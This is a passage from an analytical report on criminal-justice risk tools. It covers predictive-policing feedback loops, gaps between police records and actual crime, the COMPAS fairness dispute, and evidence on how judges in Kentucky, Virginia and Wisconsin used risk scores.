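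Errors in the outcome data would make a good forecast look less accurate than it is. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people commit new crimes, and police arrest a random half of them and nobody else. A perfect tool would give all 400 a high score and everyone else a low one. Its AUC measured against arrests would be only 0.88, because 200 of the high scorers would be counted as not having reoffended. In this example, missed crimes alone could not lower a perfect tool's AUC to 0.7, but they could hide some of a good tool's accuracy. Arrests may also reflect police attention rather than crime, which can distort the AUC in either direction.

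Chance alone could produce this ceiling on accuracy, even if records were perfect. Suppose half of a group have a 15% probability of reoffending and the other half have a 50% probability. A tool that gave every person's exact probability would have an AUC of only 0.70. Whether a man with a 50% probability reoffends may depend on an argument outside a bar months from now, which no file can record in advance. Researchers have found similar limits when predicting other events in people's lives.

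To test whether the tools lack useful data, researchers could start with one that already uses a full criminal record, add interviews or transcripts, and measure any gain in accuracy on new people. With 1,000 people, the margin of error around an AUC of 0.70 would be about 0.04, so a rise to 0.80 would be easy to detect. Researchers could also combine the tool's forecasts with those of experienced officers. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a person and a machine, with a second person to break ties, can outperform both the machine alone and a majority of three people. The people and the machine must be about equally accurate and must not make mostly the same mistakes. If adding the officers' forecasts improved accuracy, the officers would have useful information that the tool lacked.

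To test whether noise in the outcome data limits accuracy, researchers would use the same facts about the same people to predict arrests, convictions and crimes they confidentially admit to, then compare the accuracy of each prediction. The evidence so far is indirect. Nath and colleagues predicted returns to prison rather than arrests and still got an AUC of about 0.7. This suggests that unreliable arrest data is not the main cause of the limit on accuracy, although returns to prison also exclude people who are never caught.

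Chance is harder to isolate, because an unpredictable event looks the same as one that depends on an unrecorded fact. Researchers can better estimate its role by repeating the forecast as time passes. For its second and third years, the 2021 contest gave entrants information about parolees' jobs and drug tests since their release. If such facts greatly improve a forecast, then much of the risk depended on things that had not yet happened at release. Brier scores from different years are not directly comparable, because the base rate fell as the people at highest risk dropped out. A fair test would compare the forecast made at release with the later one for the same people over the same later period.

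The evidence suggests that court records can't make forecasts much more accurate. A formula using two facts, a long questionnaire and a contest open to every method all reached similar limits. Agencies that want better forecasts will therefore be tempted to collect more information about people's private lives. Pollanen opposes this and worries that his own findings could encourage it. More intrusive collection would improve accuracy somewhat if missing data are the problem, but if the problem is chance, people would give up their privacy without making the forecasts any better.

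## Whether police records measure crime or policing

A police database contains the crimes that somebody noticed and an officer wrote down. Burglary and robbery are usually noticed by the victim, but drug possession is usually noticed by a police officer, so drug records partly show where officers were looking. A forecast trained on drug arrests can send police back to a neighbourhood mainly because they were there before. Victims' reports are a better guide to crime, but victims call the police much less often in some places than in others.

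### From crime to conviction

Many crimes drop out at each step between the offence and a conviction. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a 2018 American survey in which victims said they had reported 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and officers on the scene only 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Police then decide whether to record the complaint, whether to investigate and whom to arrest. Prosecutors and courts clear some people who were arrested by mistake, but they also let some guilty people go.

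These losses harm a forecast mainly when they differ from place to place. The chance that police learn of a crime varies with race, sex and age, according to earlier research reviewed in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose 1,000 people are on probation in each of two neighbourhoods, North and South, and 300 in each commit a new crime. Suppose also that police arrest 60% of the offenders in North and 30% in South. A model trained on arrests would estimate the risk of reoffending at 18% in North and 9% in South, so its estimate for a man from North would be twice that for an otherwise identical man from South.

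Testing the model on next year's arrests will not reveal the mistake. If policing stays the same, 18% and 9% will be arrested again, and the model will look perfectly calibrated. A model that used only people's neighbourhoods would have an AUC of 0.60 for predicting arrests but 0.50, the same as guessing, for predicting crimes.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined whether police records reflect crime or policing in Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without police data, they combined a national health survey on drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other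 areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. Its predictions would have subjected black people to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm's predictions then increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked.

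The comparison is a little rough. The survey covers drug use, while police may concentrate on dealing or respond to residents' complaints about it, and national survey answers may not reflect drug use in Oakland. Lum and Isaac also assumed the 20% increase rather than measuring it. Still, differences in drug crime are unlikely to explain a 200-fold gap in arrests.

PredPol responded that it does not forecast drug crime. A company spokesman told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that such crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data were a version of the police's crime reports, not just arrests. This reply is weak because a report of drug possession usually exists only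 if an officer found the drugs. The Oakland study is strong evidence against forecasting drug crime from police records, but it provides little evidence about forecasting burglary.

### The feedback loop as an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out when such a loop gets out of control. In their model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds one ball for each crime on record, coloured by area. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the area matching its colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in.

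Suppose a visit to either area has a 10% chance of finding a crime, but the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B because of past policing. The officer will keep visiting A about 60% of the time, though the long-run share is probably between 50% and 70%. More data does not correct the imbalance, because the officer finds more crime in A simply by going there more.

If the rates differ even slightly, the result is eventually worse. Ensign and colleagues prove that with a 10% chance in A and 11% in B, the officer ends up visiting only B. The correct share for B would be 52%, since their goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime. But "eventually" can be a very long time. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, a rough calculation gives this typical path:

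| Visits so far | Share of visits going to B |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 66% |

A department with hundreds of patrols a day would get through these visits faster. The loop also speeds up when the rates are further apart or when the software stops counting old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated both, using the Oakland estimates for two areas and removing 1% of the urn's balls each day. The busier area should have received 57% of patrols, but over 1,000 days its share in the simulation moved towards 100%.

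One proposed correction is to discard more of the records from places that police visit more often. Suppose police make 900 visits to neighborhood A and 100 to neighborhood B, with a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit. They find 90 crimes in A and ten in B. The department then discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. Dividing the number of crimes by the number of visits would correct for the same difference without discarding data. Both methods require the department to know where its officers went.

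Crimes that victims report weaken the loop because they enter the records whether or not an officer visits. Let *λ*<sub>A</sub> and *λ*<sub>B</sub> be the crime rates. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the share *x* of patrols going to A settles where

*x* = *λ*<sub>A</sub>(1 + *x*) / [*λ*<sub>A</sub>(1 + *x*) + *λ*<sub>B</sub>(2 − *x*)]

The 1 in (1 + *x*) represents A's victim reports, which arrive every day, and the *x* represents discoveries, which happen only on days when the officer is there. With rates of 10% and 11%, B now gets 53.6% of patrols instead of all of them, close to the correct 52.4%. With rates of 10% and 20%, it gets 73% instead of the correct 67%. On these numbers the feedback loop is no longer a runaway one, but Ensign and colleagues stress that some distortion remains, and they also found it in simulations of PredPol.

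The urn model leaves out deterrence, which tends to lower recorded crime where police patrol. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found signs of both effects in a large American jurisdiction. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used to choose its boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar boxes with and without directed patrols.

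Serious property and violent crime was about 30% lower in the boxes that officers saw, a fall of three crimes per 1,000 boxes. This comparison is with no directed patrol, not with patrols guided by an ordinary map. But calls about shots fired rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, from an average of around 0.5, and recorded traffic incidents probably rose too. PredPol used calls about shots fired, among other data, to choose the next boxes, so patrols raised a box's future ranking through these calls while lowering it through records of serious crime.

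### Records from unlawful policing

Discarding surplus records helps only if the remaining ones describe real crimes. Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford (2019) examined "dirty data", their term for records that police made during periods of biased or unlawful practice. According to Akpinar and colleagues, Richardson's team presented three case studies in which such data may have influenced predictive policing, mostly forecasts about individuals.

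One case was Maricopa County, Arizona, where there was documented evidence of biased policing of Latino residents. Two police departments in the county used place-based software, PredPol in Mesa and a risk terrain program in Glendale. Neither the data they used nor how they used it was public, so Richardson, Schultz and Crawford could not establish whether tainted records had changed the forecasts. Their study is therefore evidence that tainted records could distort forecasts, but it does not measure the size of that risk.

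The usual corrections would not remove that danger. If half of the 90 records from area A came from arrests without good cause, discarding 90% of the records would leave nine, of which four or five would still be bad. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford also documented police discouraging victims from filing complaints in order to keep serious crime figures low, so misconduct can distort even a forecast that uses only victims' reports.

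### Arrests by race in the Los Angeles trial

The main evidence against the charge of bias comes from the Los Angeles field trials, in which a daily random draw decided whether officers got the algorithm's map or an analyst's. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, counted arrests under each. Adding up their figures for the three divisions gives these totals:

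| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrests across the divisions** | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41% | 41% |
| Latino | 45% | 46% |
| White | 14% | 13% |
| **Arrests inside the boxes** | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 49% | 56% |
| Latino | 40% | 34% |
| White | 12% | 10% |

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled with the algorithm, but so did recorded crime there. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

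The division-wide result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 3–6% of arrests happened inside the boxes. Even if all 157 extra arrests in the boxes had been of black people, the black share of all arrests would have risen by less than two percentage points. The black share of arrests inside the boxes is more relevant, and it rose from 49% to 56%. Chance could easily explain that rise, but the analysts' boxes had only 20 arrests of white people, so the trial could also have missed a real difference.

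The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who used the same department's records. As The Markup (2021) pointed out, this comparison could show only that the software was no worse than the analysts. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches and could not tell whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with. Although two of the three co-founded PredPol, they limit their result to forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and say that "pessimism may be warranted" if police forecast arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

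Jabri compared patrolled boxes with similar unpatrolled ones and found that, around the patrolled boxes, arrests for serious violence fell for white people but not for black people. Arrests of black people in traffic incidents may have risen. This is consistent with the Los Angeles result, since patrols could widen the racial gap in arrests in the same way whether an algorithm or an analyst chose the boxes.

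### Victims who do not call the police

PredPol defended itself by saying that it relies on reports from victims. Akpinar and colleagues tested how far that helps with a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. The chamber of commerce there had asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

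The researchers simulated six years of crime, deleted the unreported crimes at each district's rate, and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. Each day it picked the 50 square kilometres with the highest expected crime. Two districts show what went wrong:

| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per 1,000 residents | 180 | 130 |
| Share who reported the crime | 13% | 28% |
| Reports per 1,000 residents | 23 | 36 |
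| Predicted hot spots, as a share of the true number | 20% | 126% |

Usaquén had more victims per resident but fewer reports, so the model missed most of its hot spots and flagged too many in Kennedy. In another low-reporting district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A simple moving average of past crimes had the same bias, so a department would not avoid it by replacing the software with a map of past crimes.

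A department that knew the reporting rates could divide each forecast by the rate for its district. Akpinar and colleagues found that this gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places. In a district where few victims come forward, which streets have any reports is partly luck, and dividing every street's forecast by the same rate does not change how the streets rank. Fixing that would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas.

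The direction of the bias in an American city is also hard to guess. Research cited in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) found that people who see the police as just and legitimate are more willing to report crimes, which might suggest fewer reports from heavily policed black neighbourhoods. Yet in one study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults by black offenders on black victims, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. Neighbourhood poverty has no consistent link with reporting.

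Recent work has not solved this problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares PredPol with hot spot maps in Baltimore, but it treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose reports differ from those of similar areas. A city could use the results to decide where to run a survey, but as the paper acknowledges, an unusual pattern of reports does not show how much crime is missing from them.

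### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known accusation of bias in a court tool comes from Angwin and colleagues. They obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whom police charged with new crimes in the next two years. They opened by comparing Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, with Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old shoplifter with convictions for armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden a higher risk (8) than Prater (3), but only Prater later committed another crime. The example is consistent with bias against young people as well as bias against black people, because COMPAS gives age a lot of weight.

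The statistics are harder to explain away. These are ProPublica's counts, scaled to 1,000 people in each group, with a medium or high score counting as a flag:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 514 | 394 |
| Reoffended and flagged | 370 | 206 |
| Did not reoffend | 486 | 606 |
| Did not reoffend but flagged | 218 | 142 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

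The tool's false positive rate, the share of people it flagged among those who did not reoffend, was almost twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Among defendants who reoffended, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score.

Northpointe rejected the analysis. Its researchers argued that the scores were equally accurate for both groups and had "predictive parity", meaning that a flag was about as likely to be correct for a black defendant as for a white one. The last row of the table broadly supports them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes two further objections from other critics. One is that nobody can interpret false positive rates without considering how often each group reoffends. The other is that focusing on people wrongly flagged ignores the harm done by people the tool wrongly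 clears.

### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides had their numbers right, and simple algebra explains why they disagreed. As before, a tool that flags a share *s* of the people who will reoffend makes *sπN* correct flags among *N* people with a base rate of *π*. If its positive predictive value is PPV, then for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *π*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

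FPR = *s* × [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV]

If two groups have the same *s* and the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose that half of group A and 40% of group B will reoffend, with 1,000 people in each, and that the tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in both:

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
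|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, equal predictive value | 300 | 200 | 40% | 60% |
| Group A, equal error rates | 300 | 133 | 27% | 69% |
| Group B in both cases | 240 | 160 | 27% | 60% |

A tool can have the same predictive value and the same error rates for two groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate, the tool never wrongly flags anyone, or it never flags anyone who will reoffend, which would make it useless.

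In Broward County, base rates explain much of the gap in false positive rates, but not all of it. The odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The tool also flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, which raised the ratio of false positive rates further. Flagged black defendants were slightly more likely to reoffend than flagged white defendants, which lowered the ratio a little, to 1.9.

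### What this says about bias

The algebra shows that unequal false positive rates alone do not prove that a tool treats people of equal risk differently, since even a perfectly calibrated forecast would produce them whenever base rates differ. But the algebra does not prove that COMPAS is fair, because the base rates in the formula are rates of recorded reoffending. In the example of North and South, the true rate was 30% in both neighbourhoods, and the difference in arrests came entirely from policing. With a true measure of crime, the conflict between the two kinds of fairness would disappear there. It is impossible to tell from arrest data how much of Broward County's gap between 51% and 39% also comes from policing.

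Risk scores can still differ by race when the formula leaves race out. Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones in American data, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, so a tool that counts youth as a risk will give them higher scores on average. Some of these differences reflect real differences in risk. Ignoring group membership can also be unfair, since a tool that treats women like men may overstate women's risk.

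Many researchers have concluded that equalising error rates reduces public safety, because a court would have to release some people with higher scores and detain some with lower ones. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this. They reanalysed ProPublica's data with causal methods and report that race causes higher COMPAS scores rather than just correlating with them, and that common models make the bias in the data worse. They also concluded that adding fairness constraints does not reduce "the type of accuracy that matters".

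Their central point, that a tool can get worse at predicting arrests without making the public less safe, is sound. Suppose a court moves 100 flags from people in North to people in South, chosen at random. It will flag nine fewer people whom police later arrest, so the tool will be less accurate by the usual test. But 30 of every 100 people reoffend in both places, so the court will still flag as many people who reoffend, and public safety will be no worse.

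Whether this holds in Broward County depends on the true rates of offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say there is no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because reliable data exist only on arrests. But a lack of reliable data does not show that the rates are equal. If part of the recorded gap is real, equalising error rates will make predictions somewhat less accurate, though by less than arrest data suggest. Their causal result also depends on assumptions about which factors influence others, and COMPAS does not use race as an input, so any effect of race must reach the score through other facts, such as past arrests. The study gives good reason to distrust existing estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making scores fairer, but it does not show that no accuracy is lost.

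### What is measured well enough to forecast

The quality of a record depends mainly on who creates it, and whether they would have created it wherever the police happened to be:

| Outcome | Where the record comes from | Is it good enough to forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | The court, for everyone released | Yes |
| Gunshot injury | Hospitals and victims | Yes for who is shot, no for who shoots |
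| Robbery or aggravated assault | Mostly victims, who report about 60% | For places, if reporting rates are similar |
| Sexual assault | Victims, who report about 25% | No |
| Drug possession or traffic offence | Mostly officers | No |
| Any new arrest | Victims, witnesses and officers | Only as a forecast of arrests |

Hospital and ambulance records can fill some of the gaps in police records of violence, because they include victims who would never have called the police, such as someone an ambulance crew treats for a stab wound. Jorgensen and colleagues cite research in which analysts found stable hot spots by combining all three sources.

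Courts and probation offices could improve their own data more cheaply by recording how each new arrest began and counting arrests that followed a victim's complaint separately from those that followed a police stop. A tool that predicts well only the arrests that followed a stop is predicting whom officers will stop.

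## What judges do with risk scores

Judges often depart from risk scores, and giving them scores has so far changed little. Studies in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin found that scores shifted some decisions but did not lastingly reduce detention or clearly reduce reoffending. Judges may have departed from the scores because they ignored good advice, or because they cared about things the scores leave out, such as a defendant's youth. The first explanation better fits bail decisions in one large city, and the second better fits sentencing in Virginia.

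### Kentucky's bail law

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. By default, judges were to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but they could decide otherwise if they gave a reason. In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions and outcomes before and after the law took effect.

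Judges in Kentucky considerably changed the way they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Both changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests increased. That does not prove that judges released the wrong people, because releasing more people gives more of them the chance to miss a hearing. But supporters of risk scores had promised that courts could safely release more people by choosing them better, and Kentucky did not achieve that.

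Whether releasing more people justifies more missed hearings depends on how much harm a missed hearing does. The economist Alex Albright (2022) studied a programme that released people who would otherwise have faced financial conditions. Each year, it reduced detention by more than 25 person-years but added about 364 missed court dates, with no detectable effect on rearrest. On those figures, the programme was worthwhile if a missed hearing does less harm than 26 days in jail.

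Kentucky's records also show that a recommendation can influence judges separately from the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. Recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. If judges would have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases without a recommendation, they were lenient in 65 to 70 with one. According to *Who decides?*, McKay's (2025) account of the research, decisions changed even where the predicted risk stayed the same.

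### A recommendation's path through Virginia's courts

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing statewide in 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. Legislators wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or other lighter punishments, to free prison beds for violent ones. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a box ticked to recommend an alternative punishment.

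Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, collected evidence on what happened between the worksheet and the sentence:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Calculating the score | Officials did so for about 70% of defendants who seemed eligible |
| Considering it | About half of judges said they always or almost always did |
| Following it | Judges diverted 44% of those recommended for diversion |
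| Changing the sentence | Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it |

The last row is the best measure of influence. Defendants one point below the cutoff and one point above it are nearly alike, except that only those below have a ticked box, so the box probably explains the difference in their sentences. The 44% is a poor measure because judges would have diverted many of those people anyway, as they did 16% of defendants without a recommendation.

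A rough calculation suggests that the recommendations kept few defendants out of jail or prison. Of 1,000 eligible defendants, about 700 had a score. If a quarter of those fell below the cutoff, as the legislature intended, the worksheets recommended diversion for 175, and judges diverted 77 of them. If the six-percentage-point effect at the cutoff applied to all 175, ten or 11 avoided jail or prison because of the recommendation.

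Some of these losses had ordinary causes. The 70% is partly an artefact of data that made some ineligible people look eligible. Officials were less likely to fill in the worksheet when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence. Judges diverted more low-risk defendants in counties that had alternatives such as mental health treatment. Other judges were unimpressed by the scores. In a survey, one said of them, "I also don't go to psychics", and 38% said they relied primarily on their own experience.

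Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing the change in outcomes for eligible defendants with the change for ineligible ones over the same years. They found no net change in imprisonment or sentence length. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, but rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges evidently treated an empty box as advice against diversion, although the legislature had meant the tool only to lighten sentences.

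The main estimate was that the rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, even though moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should prevent crime without using more cells. Other measures showed no consistent rise or fall. The scores' influence on sentences also seemed to weaken over time.

### Leniency towards the young

Age was the clearest reason judges departed from the Virginia score. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine points for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. But judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. They were also more lenient towards women and the unemployed.

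Judges probably knew that young people reoffend more. Courts have long punished young people less because they consider them less mature and therefore less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges gave up some crime prevention to be lenient with the young, and that earlier research may therefore have exaggerated how badly judges predict. They also built their own risk model and found that its predictions did not explain which recommendations judges ignored. This is evidence against the idea that judges were correcting the score with other facts from the file, though they may still have had useful impressions that nobody recorded.

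In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with an actual rise of four points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation also implied slightly more reoffending. So by departing from the recommendations, judges probably prevented some of the reduction in imprisonment that Virginia legislators wanted, but not a reduction in crime.

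Judges' departures from the recommendations also differed by race. Among defendants not recommended for diversion, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Across the state, the racial gap in sentencing did not detectably change. In the half of courts that responded most to the score, however, incarceration of black defendants rose by about four points relative to white defendants, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises an experiment in which giving judges risk information made their sentences harsher for relatively poor defendants but not for affluent ones.

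Stevenson and Doleac considered two other explanations for the disappointing results. One was that prison makes high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which could cancel out the benefit of locking them up, but they found that incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the forecasts were too weak. Even their own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, so judges might not have prevented much crime even if they had always followed the score.

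### The Dane County trial

The statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly selected the cases in which the judge at a defendant's first hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and a recommendation based on it. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

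Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from their counts:

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

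Judges who had not seen the recommendation matched it 70% of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it. Cash bail remained about as common as before.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to get round the selective labels problem, which randomisation made possible. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond. Let *G* be the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond, and *R* the share who received one and did behave well. The share who got cash bail unnecessarily is then *G* − *R*. Nobody knows *G*, but it should be the same in both groups because chance decided who was in each. The difference in unnecessary cash bail is therefore

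(*G* − *R*<sub>with</sub>) − (*G* − *R*<sub>without</sub>) = *R*<sub>without</sub> − *R*<sub>with</sub>

and *G* drops out. If 60% of defendants in the group without scores received a signature bond and behaved well, compared with 62% in the group with scores, the scores reduced unnecessary cash bail by two percentage points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in either kind of mistake, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new crime or a new violent crime. But the trial was very unlikely to find one, because the scores changed so few decisions. If the recommendation was right in 60% of the cases where it changed the judge's mind and wrong in the other 40%, the error rate would fall by 20% of 5.6 points, or about 1.1 points. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, chance typically moves an error rate by about two points.

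Seeing scores in half the cases may also have affected how the judge decided the others, for example by teaching the judge which facts the PSA counts. That would make the two groups of cases more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to show how the design of such a trial can change the estimated effect on judges.

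The researchers also asked how the PSA would have done without a judge. No defendant's bail was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, the PSA alone did significantly worse than the judge on missed hearings and violence, mainly because it recommended cash bail unnecessarily. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because local officials choose which recommendation goes with each combination of scores, as *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains. Dane County's officials had chosen a harsher policy than the judge's, which raised the error rate of the recommendations. The error rate is also a poor way to judge predictions of violence. Only about 5% of defendants were accused of it, so never setting cash bail would produce a much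 lower error rate than either the judge or the PSA. In a fairer test, the score would recommend cash bail for exactly as many people as the judge did.

Less rigorous studies are more favourable to risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review that pooled 22 observational studies. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. If half of defendants went to jail without a tool, 39% would go to jail with one. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, often because courts that adopt a tool tend to make other changes at the same time.

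### Judges who override the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made the comparison that the Dane County study lacked. They used data from 2016 to early 2020 on bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had its own risk score. For a judge who released 800 of 1,000 defendants, they estimated how many of the 800 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again, and compared that with the number among the 800 the judge released. Because the number released is the same, a judge does worse on this test only by ranking defendants less accurately than the algorithm, not by being stricter or more lenient.

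The researchers estimated how jailed low scorers would have behaved by comparing judges, who received their cases more or less at random. Suppose judges who release 80% of low scorers see 10% of them get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 11%. Extending the line suggests 12% if a judge released them all. (The numbers are invented.)

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 19 extra cases for every 800 people released. 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm, but as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, the sample had only 62 judges, so this is about six people. The result also depends on extending the line correctly to the unseen defendants. If they could have behaved in any way at all, the share of judges who do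 worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The better judges did not override more often, and they treated the recorded facts much as their colleagues did. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked:

| | Better judges | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factors they said mattered more | Mental health, drug use, finances | Race and other demographic facts |
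| Out-of-state address, a poor guide to risk | Gave it less weight | Jailed more people because of it |
| After another defendant's arrest for serious violence while on release | Reacted less | Jailed more low-risk people |
| Conditions of release | More treatment and counselling | More money bail |

The two groups were similar in years of experience and political affiliation, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the unrecorded facts that matter, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, though nobody has yet shown that such training works.

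Experiments with members of the public also suggest that a person using an algorithm usually predicts less accurately than the algorithm alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which people who saw algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still less accurately than the algorithm. In another, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

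### Scores as political cover

Judges can also use a score to protect themselves from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, newspapers may report it, but hardly anyone notices when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. A low score gives the judge a second opinion to point to. Albright thinks this is why recommendations independently affected judges' decisions in Kentucky.

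Virginia's separate score for sex offenders fits this explanation. The state designed it only to lengthen sentences, by raising the upper limit for people with high scores. But after courts adopted it, people convicted of rape were five percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores made judges feel safer being lenient, and several judges told them so. The score gave no probability of reoffending, so judges could not have learned from it that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

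Political pressure can also push the other way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, which counts against the view that judges usually ignore useful warnings.

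*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that relying on a score can also damage a judge's standing if the score misrepresents the defendant's risk. A judge who worries about this might ignore even a score that is usually accurate.

### Telling mistakes from mercy

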